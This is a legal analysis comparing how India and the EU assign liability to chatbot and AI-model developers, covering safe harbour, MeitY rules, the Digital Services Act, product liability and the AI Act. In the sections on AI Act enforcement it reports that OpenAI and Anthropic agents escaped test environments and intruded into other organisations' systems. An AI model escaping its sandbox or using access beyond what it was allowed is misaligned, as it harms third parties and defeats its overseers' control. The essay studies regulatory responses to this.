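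A word-for-word quotation from a page that ChatGPT has just retrieved is easier to call third-party information. OpenAI would still have to satisfy the neutrality condition, because its system chose which passage to show, but ordinary search engines also choose the extracts they display. When a model instead reproduces text from its training data without looking anything up, as it sometimes can, nobody has supplied a record for OpenAI to pass on. The user may be unable to tell which kind of quotation they are reading, and a claimant would need OpenAI's logs and an engineer to explain them. That is a good reason to leave the question to a trial.

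If a user makes a chat public through a link on OpenAI's site, OpenAI hosts her questions as an intermediary. Publishing the chat may make her responsible for spreading the answers, but OpenAI's own model still wrote them.

### The government's answer in Parliament

Ten weeks after Kapur's order, the government declined to classify chatbots as a group as either intermediaries or originators. In a written reply to the opposition member Manish Tewari on 29 July 2026, Jitin Prasada said that each service's status depends on its nature and functions. Prasada also described the Act as technology-neutral, according to Outlook India's *Generative AI safe harbour status dependent on function*. The government was still consulting on policy for new technologies, and any new law would go through the normal legislative process.

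The reply is compatible with Kapur's order, which also considered what ChatGPT does. But the order is harder to reconcile with the government's account of its own rules. In the same reply, the government said that intermediaries must use technical tools to stop users "creating, generating, modifying or disseminating" unlawful synthetic content. This assumes that a service can generate content for a user and remain an intermediary, whereas Kapur treated generation as the reason ChatGPT is not one. Both can be right only if the user counts as the maker of a picture she describes in detail and the company counts as the maker of an answer ChatGPT composes. Neither the rules nor the reply makes that distinction.

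Deciding a company's status by function also makes compliance hard to plan. A company has to set up its complaints procedure and filters before anyone types a prompt, but it may learn its status for a given answer only when a court examines that answer. A cautious company would apply the IT Rules to its whole service, though a bolder one could deny that the Rules cover its answers at all, as OpenAI did in Calcutta.

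### What an originator gains and loses

The table compares the two positions for a single answer from a chatbot, on the rules in force in December 2026.

| | If the company is an intermediary | If the company is an originator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Available if it meets section 79's conditions | Unavailable |
| Three-hour removal after an order or official notice | Required to keep safe harbour | Not required by the IT Rules, though a court can order removal itself |
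| Filters and labels for synthetic images and sound | Required | Not required for its own output |
| Two-hour response to complaints about sexual images | Required | Not required for its own output |
| Civil or criminal liability | Only if safe harbour fails and the case is proved | If the case is proved |

An originator is not automatically liable. OpenAI called itself one and still won in May, because IndiaMART could not show that it had suffered a legal wrong. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT had published nothing about IndiaMART that could disparage it. It could not make the same argument about a false statement that its chatbot had written to a user about Dr Rao.

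The status would not free OpenAI from the IT Rules entirely either. OpenAI stores prompts and uploaded files for its users, and it looks like an ordinary intermediary for those records. If a user uploads an unlawful picture and publishes it through a shared chat, OpenAI would still need to remove it on notice to keep its immunity for that picture.

Treating the company as the originator of its output replaces duties to act in advance with liability afterwards. This may suit a false accusation, where an identifiable victim has a reason to sue and a court can award damages. It works less well for labels on synthetic video, since an unlabelled but lawful video may give nobody a claim. The removal deadlines would also stop applying to output that the company stores, where a quick response might help a victim most.

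Kapur saw that neither category was satisfactory. The judge called for the issue to be addressed through legislation, "not only through Government Advisories", with liability divided between developers and users according to their control over the system and their part in using it. That division would still leave out deployers, such as a bank that runs its customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model. OpenAI would have trained the model and the bank would have written the chatbot's standing instructions, but it is unclear from Kapur's order which of them would be the originator of its answers.

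## India's review of safe harbour and its planned AI law

Six months before Justice Kapur called for legislation, a MeitY-appointed committee also concluded that the IT Act describes AI companies poorly. It wanted Parliament to amend the Act but saw no need for a separate AI law. Ministers now say India needs one, although by 6 December 2026 they had published neither a bill nor their promised consultation paper.

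### The committee's guidelines

MeitY formed the committee in July 2025 and released its non-binding report, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), that November. The committee thought existing law could deal with many of the risks, such as deepfakes that impersonate someone, so it saw no need for a separate law "at this stage". It described India's general approach as governing the uses of AI through each sector's regulator rather than regulating "the underlying technology itself". For example, a bank with an AI adviser would answer to the Reserve Bank, but the company that trained the model would have no regulator of its own.

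The committee was less satisfied with the IT Act and asked how its broad definition of an intermediary would apply to systems that generate data from prompts "or even autonomously". It also thought section 79 probably gives no immunity to many systems that generate or modify content. Khaitan & Co (2025), summarising the report for clients, called it "questionable" whether the definition covers generative models.

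The committee then asked for more thought about developers and deployers that neglect their due diligence under the IT Act. But a developer has these duties only if it is an intermediary. Three months later MeitY issued its rules on synthetic content without settling which developers are intermediaries.

The committee proposed "a graded liability system", in which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. Suppose a health website's chatbot, built on another company's model, falsely accuses Dr Rao. The developer might be liable for a model prone to inventing accusations, and the website for letting its chatbot discuss named doctors. The committee did not explain how a court would award damages under this system. If each company owed only its own share, Dr Rao would lose part of her compensation when one of them was bankrupt or beyond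 the reach of Indian courts. If each owed the full sum, she could claim all of it from either company, and the companies could settle the split between themselves.

The committee's examples of duties, such as content removal, complaint handling and transparency reports, mostly come from platform regulation. It listed loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security among the risks, but relied largely on voluntary measures to address them. Regulators might later make some of these measures compulsory.

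One of its lesser-known proposals, which is closer to what a developer does, would let companies test new systems in a regulatory sandbox with "reasonable legal immunities". To qualify, they would have to publish what they had tested, which safeguards they had applied and what risks they had seen. Unlike Section 79, which protects a host for leaving content alone, this immunity would reward a developer for examining its own model.

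### How the government came round to a new law

At first the government followed the committee. In December 2025 it told the upper house of Parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February, describes a plan to look for gaps in the law first, then make amendments, and introduce new laws only in the long term.

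On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the inter-ministerial body that the committee had recommended, called the AI Governance and Economic Group. The IT minister chairs it, and its ten members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers and a representative of the National Security Council's secretariat. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) requires the group to study emerging risks, "regulatory gaps" and the need for legal amendments, forecast AI's effects on jobs, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". None of the members is from the law ministry, which is odd for a group that will consider changes to the law. A few days later MeitY added an advisory committee of academics, technologists and policy specialists, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*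 (2026).

By the end of April, some unnamed senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that rules exist for internet companies but that AI presents "a different set of challenges". Such a framework would depart from the committee's approach by regulating companies for making models as well as for using them.

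S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, made the first clear statement on the record on 3 July, eight months after signing the foreword to the guidelines. He said that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the initial concerns, but "We may need to make a new law". He gave no timetable, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

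Later that month, newspapers reported that the government was looking for gaps in the IT Act and the guidelines. Outlook Business, which summarises reports from Business Standard and The Indian Express without naming an official, lists several subjects under review, including synthetic media, data ownership, AI agents (which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) and the liability of companies that develop advanced models. The law might also set a risk framework for companies that launch new AI services in India, according to *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (ओझा, 2026), a report in Business Standard's Hindi edition.

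Outlook Business describes the review as examining whether AI companies should "continue" to receive an intermediary's protection. "Continue" implies that they already have it, but the committee and the Calcutta High Court both doubted this, and a minister declined to confirm it in Parliament that month.

Safe harbour suits AI agents even less than it suits chatbots. If an agent buys the wrong non-refundable ticket or deletes a customer's files, the harm comes from the agent's action rather than from something a person read. Section 79 concerns liability for third-party information, so whether the agent's developer was an intermediary would hardly matter. The customer would have to rely on contract, consumer law or negligence.

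### The consultation paper

On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would form the basis for the regulations, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026). *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw called safety "the most important point" and named deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills among the topics. The reported topics did not include the classification of AI companies, which the committee had treated as a central gap.

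Vaishnaw also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that industry "has to take the primary responsibility". This could equally mean imposing strict duties on developers, backed by technical standards, or letting developers write their own rules.

According to EconoTimes, Vaishnaw said on 23 October that AI's risks now justified a law and further regulation, and that the consultation paper would appear in the coming weeks, without giving a date. On 6 December, a month after the original deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked it to global concerns about AI and encryption.

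MeitY's reason is understandable, since a paper that describes what advanced models can do may be out of date within months. But the models will probably keep changing while the ministry revises its draft, and a consultation paper does not bind the government. MeitY could ask the public who should be liable for a model's output without first deciding which models count as advanced.

There is also a democratic case for a statute. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, objects that a single ministry writes the rules under the IT Act without a vote in Parliament, so the rules are easy to issue and just as easy to reverse. His example is the permission requirement of March 2024, which lasted two weeks.

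Pattanaik also wants the law to bind the state. In Telangana, a government computer system confused a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name, and she lost her subsidised rice. Officials trusted the system and left her to prove that she was poor. Safe-harbour law would not help in such a case, however broadly a court reads "intermediary", because nobody was trying to hold a company liable for someone else's content.

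### Platforms that rank posts

In November 2026, unnamed officials told Business Standard that the government was separately considering whether to withdraw section 79's protection from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress users' posts. The officials called the discussions preliminary, and MeitY did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The plan rests on the idea that a company should be responsible for its choices. Suppose Arun posts his false accusation about Dr Rao to ten followers. A service that only delivers the post shows it to those ten people. A social network's algorithm may predict that the post will hold people's attention and show it to a million strangers, in which case most of the damage to Dr Rao follows from the network's choice. That is a good reason to hold the network responsible for promoting the post, but a weaker reason to hold it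 responsible for storing the post, which it would have done without any algorithm. Parliament could withdraw the exemption for promotion and keep it for storage.

One official asked who should be responsible if a platform inadvertently shows explicit content to a user under 18. Withdrawing safe harbour would not settle that, because it would only remove a defence. Some of this content may be lawful for adults, so Parliament would still need a law against showing it to children.

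The plan's scope is also unclear. An official said that only peer-to-peer messaging services that do not interfere with the content would keep their protection. Taken literally, that would also remove protection from a small hobby forum that lists posts by date, even though its owner does not promote any of them.

MeitY cannot carry out the plan through the IT Rules, because the exemption is in the Act, which only Parliament can amend. The officials expect the necessary consultation to take some time. A court could achieve part of the plan sooner by ruling that a recommendation algorithm selects who receives a post, but such a ruling would depend on the particular platform's system and the facts of the case.

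The officials also expect a proposal to let people ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. One said that removing most such content now requires a police complaint or a court order, but the IT Rules already require platforms to act within two hours on a person's complaint about sexual images or impersonation. The proposal would mainly help people with deepfakes outside those categories.

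Digital-rights groups have opposed weakening safe harbour for years. When the government was reportedly preparing to strip Twitter, Facebook and YouTube of their immunity, Access Now warned that this would "decisively tip the scales in favour of censorship". Amnesty International (2026) objected that MeitY's draft amendments of March 2026 would dilute safe harbour and turn platforms into "enforcement arms of the state". Tech Observer reported that SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, argued that platforms would delete lawful posts in advance to keep their protection.

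Their argument is even stronger against the November plan, because a platform without safe harbour could not protect itself by waiting for a court order. It would have to judge each doubtful post before its algorithm promoted it, and the easiest course would be to limit the reach of anything controversial. The groups' objection is weaker where a platform can stop promoting a post without deleting it, since Arun has no obvious right to an audience of a million. But that distinction would help a government critic little if nobody saw their posts.

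MeitY's discussions also cover closer oversight of social media and advance notice of product changes, according to an Indian Express report cited by SFLC.in (2026). Requiring notice is milder than requiring permission, as MeitY did in 2024, because companies don't have to wait for approval. Advance notice might have let officials question X before Grok began altering strangers' photographs in public. But like an approval rule, a notice rule would need to define which changes it covers. It would also need to stop officials from treating a notice as a request for permission.

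### Consequences for a model developer

The November plan would barely affect a company that offers only a chatbot, because the company does not run a social network and probably has no safe harbour for its chatbot's answers anyway. But the plan's reasoning would still hurt the company in court. If a platform loses protection because its algorithm selects which posts people see, a company whose model generates every word is very unlikely to get the same protection.

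The change would affect MeitY and any social network with its own chatbot much more. If Parliament removed X's exemption altogether, MeitY could no longer threaten X with its loss, as it did in January over Grok. MeitY would have the same problem enforcing the duties to label and filter synthetic content, because the penalty for breaching them is also the loss of safe harbour. Unless Parliament added fines or another sanction, a plan meant to make large platforms more accountable would remove their main reason to follow the IT Rules.

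The platforms would then face ordinary liability for the AI-made pictures they promote, and some would probably demand better metadata from the companies that make image generators. Those demands would affect developers that want large platforms to accept their models' pictures, but they would not address the private use of a model to plan a crime.

Amending the definitions, as the committee proposed, would affect developers more directly. Parliament could declare them intermediaries for what their models generate, but they would then have an intermediary's duties without its protection unless Parliament also relaxed the neutrality condition. If Parliament excluded them instead, claimants would know whom to sue, but the 2026 rules would not cover developers of image generators for their own output. A separate category with its own duties would avoid both problems, but those duties would have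 to cover testing and changing the model as well as removing answers.

A separate AI law could impose such duties without mentioning safe harbour, and it could let a regulator impose fines or halt a release. The European Union already places duties on model developers through a separate law. But if India's drafters followed the committee in preferring to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, most of the duties would fall on businesses that use the model, such as a bank or a health website, which can neither retrain it nor inspect how the developer tested it.

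Open-weight models would make it harder to decide which developers the law covers. The framework that officials described in April would apply to companies "operating or offering their AI tools and services in India". A foreign developer that publishes its weights on a website abroad may have no office, customers or servers in India, even if thousands of Indian firms download the model. The law would have to state whether publishing weights worldwide counts as offering them in India. If publishing does not count, the law's duties would apply only to the Indian firms that run the model.

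## The European Union: separate laws for hosts, products and AI models

Indian officials and judges have mostly looked for a single category that fits a chatbot company. The choice of category matters less in the European Union, where separate laws cover the company's different activities. The Digital Services Act covers it as a host when it stores users' words. The new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers it as a manufacturer when it supplies software. The AI Act of 2024 covers it as a provider when it puts a general-purpose model on the market. OpenAI does all three, and its status under one law does not exempt it from the others.

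| | Digital Services Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under it | Carrying or storing users' information | Supplying a product, including software | Placing a model on the EU market |
| What follows | An exemption from liability, and separate duties of care | Compensation for injury without proof of fault | Duties to document the model and, for the most capable, to test and secure it |
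| Who enforces it | National regulators, and the Commission for the largest services | Injured people, in national courts | The Commission |
| Sanction | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Damages | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Conduits, caches and hosts

The Digital Services Act took over its exemptions from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 almost unchanged. Article 4 protects a conduit, such as a broadband provider, on the same three neutrality conditions as section 79. Article 5 protects a service that caches material, meaning that it keeps a temporary copy only to speed up delivery to later users. The service may not alter the copy and must delete it promptly when it learns that the original is gone. Article 6 protects a host, which may store material for years, as long as it does not know the material is illegal and removes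 it promptly once it finds out.

An EU host, unlike an Indian one, does not have to meet the conditions for conduits, but it can lose its exemption by taking an active role in handling the material. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace takes such a role when it helps sellers present or promote their offers, and so cannot rely on the exemption for those offers.

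A private complaint can give a host the knowledge that ends its protection. Under Article 16, a notice has this effect if a diligent host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. If Dr Rao practised in Hamburg and complained about Arun's forum post, her letter could give the forum that knowledge. In India, only a court order or a government notice can do so. She would be wise to enclose proof that she still holds her licence, since the forum cannot tell from the post alone that the post is false.

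Article 8 forbids authorities to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A court that has found a post unlawful may still order a host to remove identical or equivalent copies, as the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019). The ban protects users' posts from blanket surveillance. It has little bearing on a duty to test a model, because a developer that tests its own model is not searching through other people's information.

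The EU also separates a platform's duties from its immunity. If a social network fails to assess its risks or handle complaints properly, a regulator can fine it, but the network keeps its immunity for users' posts. Under India's IT Rules, the only sanction is the loss of safe harbour.

### Why a chatbot's answer falls outside the exemptions

All three exemptions apply only to information "provided by a recipient of the service", which in practice means a user. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer applied this condition to AI in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), writing that people who request information with a prompt "can hardly be said to provide this information". Binns and Edwards quote the passage in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) and describe a scholarly consensus that language models are not platforms and should not have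 platforms' defences. They add that the AI companies' terms of service often read like a platform's, which may explain some of the confusion.

The preamble to the Digital Services Act supports the same conclusion. Under Recital 18, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself.

A chatbot company has its strongest case if the user supplies the substance, as when Bina pastes in an article and asks for a translation. A court might accept that the translated accusation is still her information. Even so, Article 6 exempts a company from liability for *storing* information. It would protect the company for keeping the translation in Bina's history, but it does not mention composing the translation, which is a different activity.

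A company could also argue that websites are recipients of its search function, since the Act's definition of a recipient includes people who use a service to make information accessible. This argument could help the company when its chatbot quotes a newspaper's page, but would not help when the chatbot adds something the newspaper never wrote.

Hacker and colleagues wanted lawmakers to extend some platform duties, including the system for notices about illegal content, to large generative models. This is coherent in the EU, where a legislature can impose a duty on a company without giving it an exemption. In India, the same proposal would require an amendment to the IT Act.

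### German courts on statements and song lyrics

German courts have gone furthest in deciding whether machine-generated text is the operator's own content. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on Google's autocomplete, which had linked a company to Scientology when people typed in its founder's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's software had formed them, but held Google responsible only if it failed to act after a complaint. Google therefore had no exemption for third-party content, but ordinary German law on the duty to check gave it something close to notice and takedown.

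Later courts were stricter. In February 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel held the operator of a business-information site directly responsible after its software matched a notice about an insolvent company to the wrong firm. The operator argued that the process was automatic, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to publish what the software produced.

The Regional Court of Hamburg applied similar reasoning to a chatbot in September 2025. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a campaign group funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, reasoning that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on Grok's account. This reasoning depends on publication by a public account, so it does not automatically cover a private ChatGPT answer to one person.

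These courts gave little weight to automation. By contrast, an English judge held in 2009 that Google did not publish the defamatory extracts in its search results, partly because no human had reviewed them. Binns and Edwards call this reasoning the "automation fallacy", since companies design and tune their algorithms carefully, and for profit. They have a point, but the judge's practical worry that nobody can ensure a phrase will never reappear still applies to chatbots.

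In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that the memorised text in its parameters was a copy under copyright law, and that the answers were further infringements. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output. The court disagreed because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had selected the training data and designed the model.

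The Munich court's finding that the model contains a copy is contestable. A week earlier the High Court in London, applying British law in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, had held that an image model which stores no pictures is not an infringing copy of them. The Munich court's conclusion about users is more relevant to safe harbour and easier to defend, because a person who asks for the words of a song has not provided them. The judges left some room for the opposite conclusion where a user works hard to extract or dictate a particular text, much as Indian law might treat Bina as the author of an accusation that she dictated.

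### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act applies to ChatGPT even though ChatGPT has been refused an exemption for its answers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. This category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT creates for elections, minors, mental well-being and public security.

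Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users. In 2023 they had argued for ChatGPT's designation under the DSA, relying on Article 3(j), which defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". The definition also allows results "in any format", so both a list and a paragraph with links can qualify.

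The designation's scope is less clear. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of an election. A request for the names of the local candidates should fall under the Act, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not, even though misinformation could surface there. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the Act could still reach such discussions, because OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one of those. If the Commission rejects that reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT chooses sources for a question about a candidate but not how it persuades a hesitant voter.

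Stan also argues that the other available label, very large online *platform*, would have carried safe harbour and implied that a model's output is third-party material. The argument has some merit, because the Act defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service. But the label would not have protected OpenAI, because Article 6 would still have covered only what users provide, whatever the Commission called the service. The search-engine label has a similar implication, since the Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service. OpenAI will no doubt cite that definition if it is sued over an answer based on a web search, but it would still be an intermediary only for the pages it finds.

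*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that chatbots are the next stage of search engines and social media, and that the Digital Services Act suits them better than the AI Act because it deals with online media directly. The paper contends that the AI Act, by focusing on measurable risk, overlooks how chatbots shape public opinion and how their owners profit from attention. That criticism is fair for election information, and under the designation vetted researchers will be able to demand data from OpenAI to study such risks, a power the AI Act does not give them. But media law is poorly suited to a model that writes working attack code for one customer in private, because the code has no audience and does not harm public debate.

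### Software as a product

Product liability depends on whether a product was safe enough, not on who wrote a particular sentence. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one, Directive 2024/2853, lists software as a product in Article 4, and its preamble includes AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. This applies whether users download the software or reach it through the internet, and whether or not the company charges them, so long as it supplies the software commercially.

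A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use and misuse, and the product's ability to learn after its release. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. This rule suits chatbots because their developers keep changing them.

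Claims about neural networks are hard to prove, so the directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence.

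The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation, so Dr Rao could not use it to claim for a chatbot's false statement that she had lost her licence. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into could not use it either.

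In *VI v Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product, since the mistake lay in the advice and not in the paper. The Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product. A chatbot company will rely on this to defend a claim from a user who took a dangerous dose that its chatbot recommended.

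I expect that defence to be weaker for a chatbot than for a newspaper, though no EU court has settled the point. A chatbot's software computes the advice rather than printing what an author wrote, so bad advice can be a malfunction of the product, as when a navigation system directs a driver into a river.

The Commission had planned a companion law for harms that product liability does not cover. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have helped people suing over someone's fault, for instance after an AI system wrongly rejected their job application. If they showed that a company had broken certain duties, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Such claimants now depend on each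 country's own rules of proof.

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

Product liability arises after an injury, whereas the AI Act imposes duties on model developers before anyone is hurt. These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

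Stricter duties apply to a general-purpose model with systemic risk, roughly one whose abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps that computers perform. A common rule of thumb gives the figure for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in training

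The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each fragment and four to calculate the corrections. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments therefore takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

A developer can check this threshold for itself, unlike MeitY's "unreliable" test of 2024. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. But compute does not measure ability, and better training methods let smaller models catch up. The Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, change the threshold, and accept a developer's argument that a model above it poses no such risk.

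Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to:

- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from its "development, the placing on the market, or the use";
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

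A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of these risks depends on whether a company hosts content, and a takedown notice would not help against most of them.

The duty to report incidents is the least certain. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It was written for finished AI systems. If an agent breaks into another company's servers, the incident may fall outside this definition, or fall within it only if "property" is read broadly.

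OpenAI reported its agents' intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face to the AI Office but did not formally report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv infers that the company may read its reporting duty narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. That is a serious weakness, because incidents that stop short of disaster let a regulator learn with the least harm.

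### Requests for information and the planned investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine its developer (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August. Euractiv reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026).

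Attention then turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments over the summer and entered other organisations' systems. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

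By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings that month or in January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called the existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

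### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The investigations may fail because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they reach the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers whom Constantin cites conclude that the Act does not cover them. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

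The Act's wording supports the lawyers' reading. It lists testing among the exempt activities, and the legislature presumably meant to exempt it. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory has to be able to build and examine a dangerous prototype before it can know what safeguards to add. The same article does exclude testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which do not include an agent's escape from a closed test.

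The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which obliges developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's *development*. That word would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt. The two provisions can be reconciled if a developer owes the duty because it already has a systemic-risk model on the market, and must then consider how its continuing work on that model could cause harm. On this reading, whether the exemption applies depends largely on which model escaped. If it was a version of one already on the market, the testing did not come before the model's release. If it was an unreleased successor, the exemption probably applies, at least to the test itself.

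That result would be a problem for safety, because developers keep their most capable models in-house for a time, and those models are the most likely to defeat a test environment. Other EU law still applies despite the exemption, so a victim of an intrusion could invoke data-protection law or national rules on hacking and negligence, but none of those laws would let the AI Office inspect the test environment in advance. If the Commission loses on this point, the legislature will have to amend the Act to cover models that a company uses only internally.

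### One chatbot under three laws

Suppose a company has trained the 400-billion-parameter model described above and offers it in Germany as a chatbot with web search. Dr Rao, Arun and Bina all live in Hamburg.

Arun pastes his false accusation about Dr Rao into the chatbot, asks for comments and publishes the whole chat through a link on the company's site. Because the company hosts his text, it has the Article 6 exemption for that text until it learns that the text is illegal. A well-documented letter from Dr Rao would probably be enough to give it that knowledge. If the chatbot adds that she was also fined for fraud, the exemption does not cover that remark, even though it appears on the same page. Dr Rao can seek an injunction under German law, and the Hamburg court's order against xAI suggests that she would have a good chance of getting one. She cannot claim compensation under the Product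 Liability Directive, because the only harm is to her reputation.

Bina asks how much of a common painkiller she can take. The chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose, and she damages her liver. The hosting exemption is irrelevant because the advice came from the company's software. If the company placed this version on the market after 9 December 2026, she can claim under national law implementing the new directive. The company will argue that it supplied information, not a product, and that it warned her that the chatbot could make mistakes. A warning in small print should not protect the company if it advertises the chatbot for everyday health questions, because a product's presentation is relevant under Article 7.

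If a health website had built its service on the developer's model, Bina could sue the website as manufacturer of the finished product and the developer as manufacturer of a defective component. Each would be liable to her for the full amount, which settles a question that India's committee left open.

The AI Act gives neither woman compensation. Its duties began when the company trained the model and apply whether or not anybody complains. The company must test whether the chatbot can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and must protect the model's weights from theft. A single false remark about a doctor is not a systemic risk, but a tendency to give dangerous medical advice to millions might be. If so, a breach of the Act could help Bina in court, because the directive presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred.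 It is unclear whether a court would count Article 55 among those requirements.

Because the chatbot also searches the web, the company would count as a search engine provider under the Digital Services Act, and it would have the additional duties if the chatbot had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission is already investigating X over Grok under the equivalent duties for platforms.

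### Gaps and overlaps

None of the three laws covers damage to reputation. The Digital Services Act takes away a defence but doesn't give Dr Rao a claim, so she depends on national defamation and personality law, which varies by country. Binns and Edwards think data-protection law may serve people like her better, because it gives them a right throughout the EU to have false personal data corrected or erased. They concede that engineers don't yet know whether a fact can be reliably erased from a trained model.

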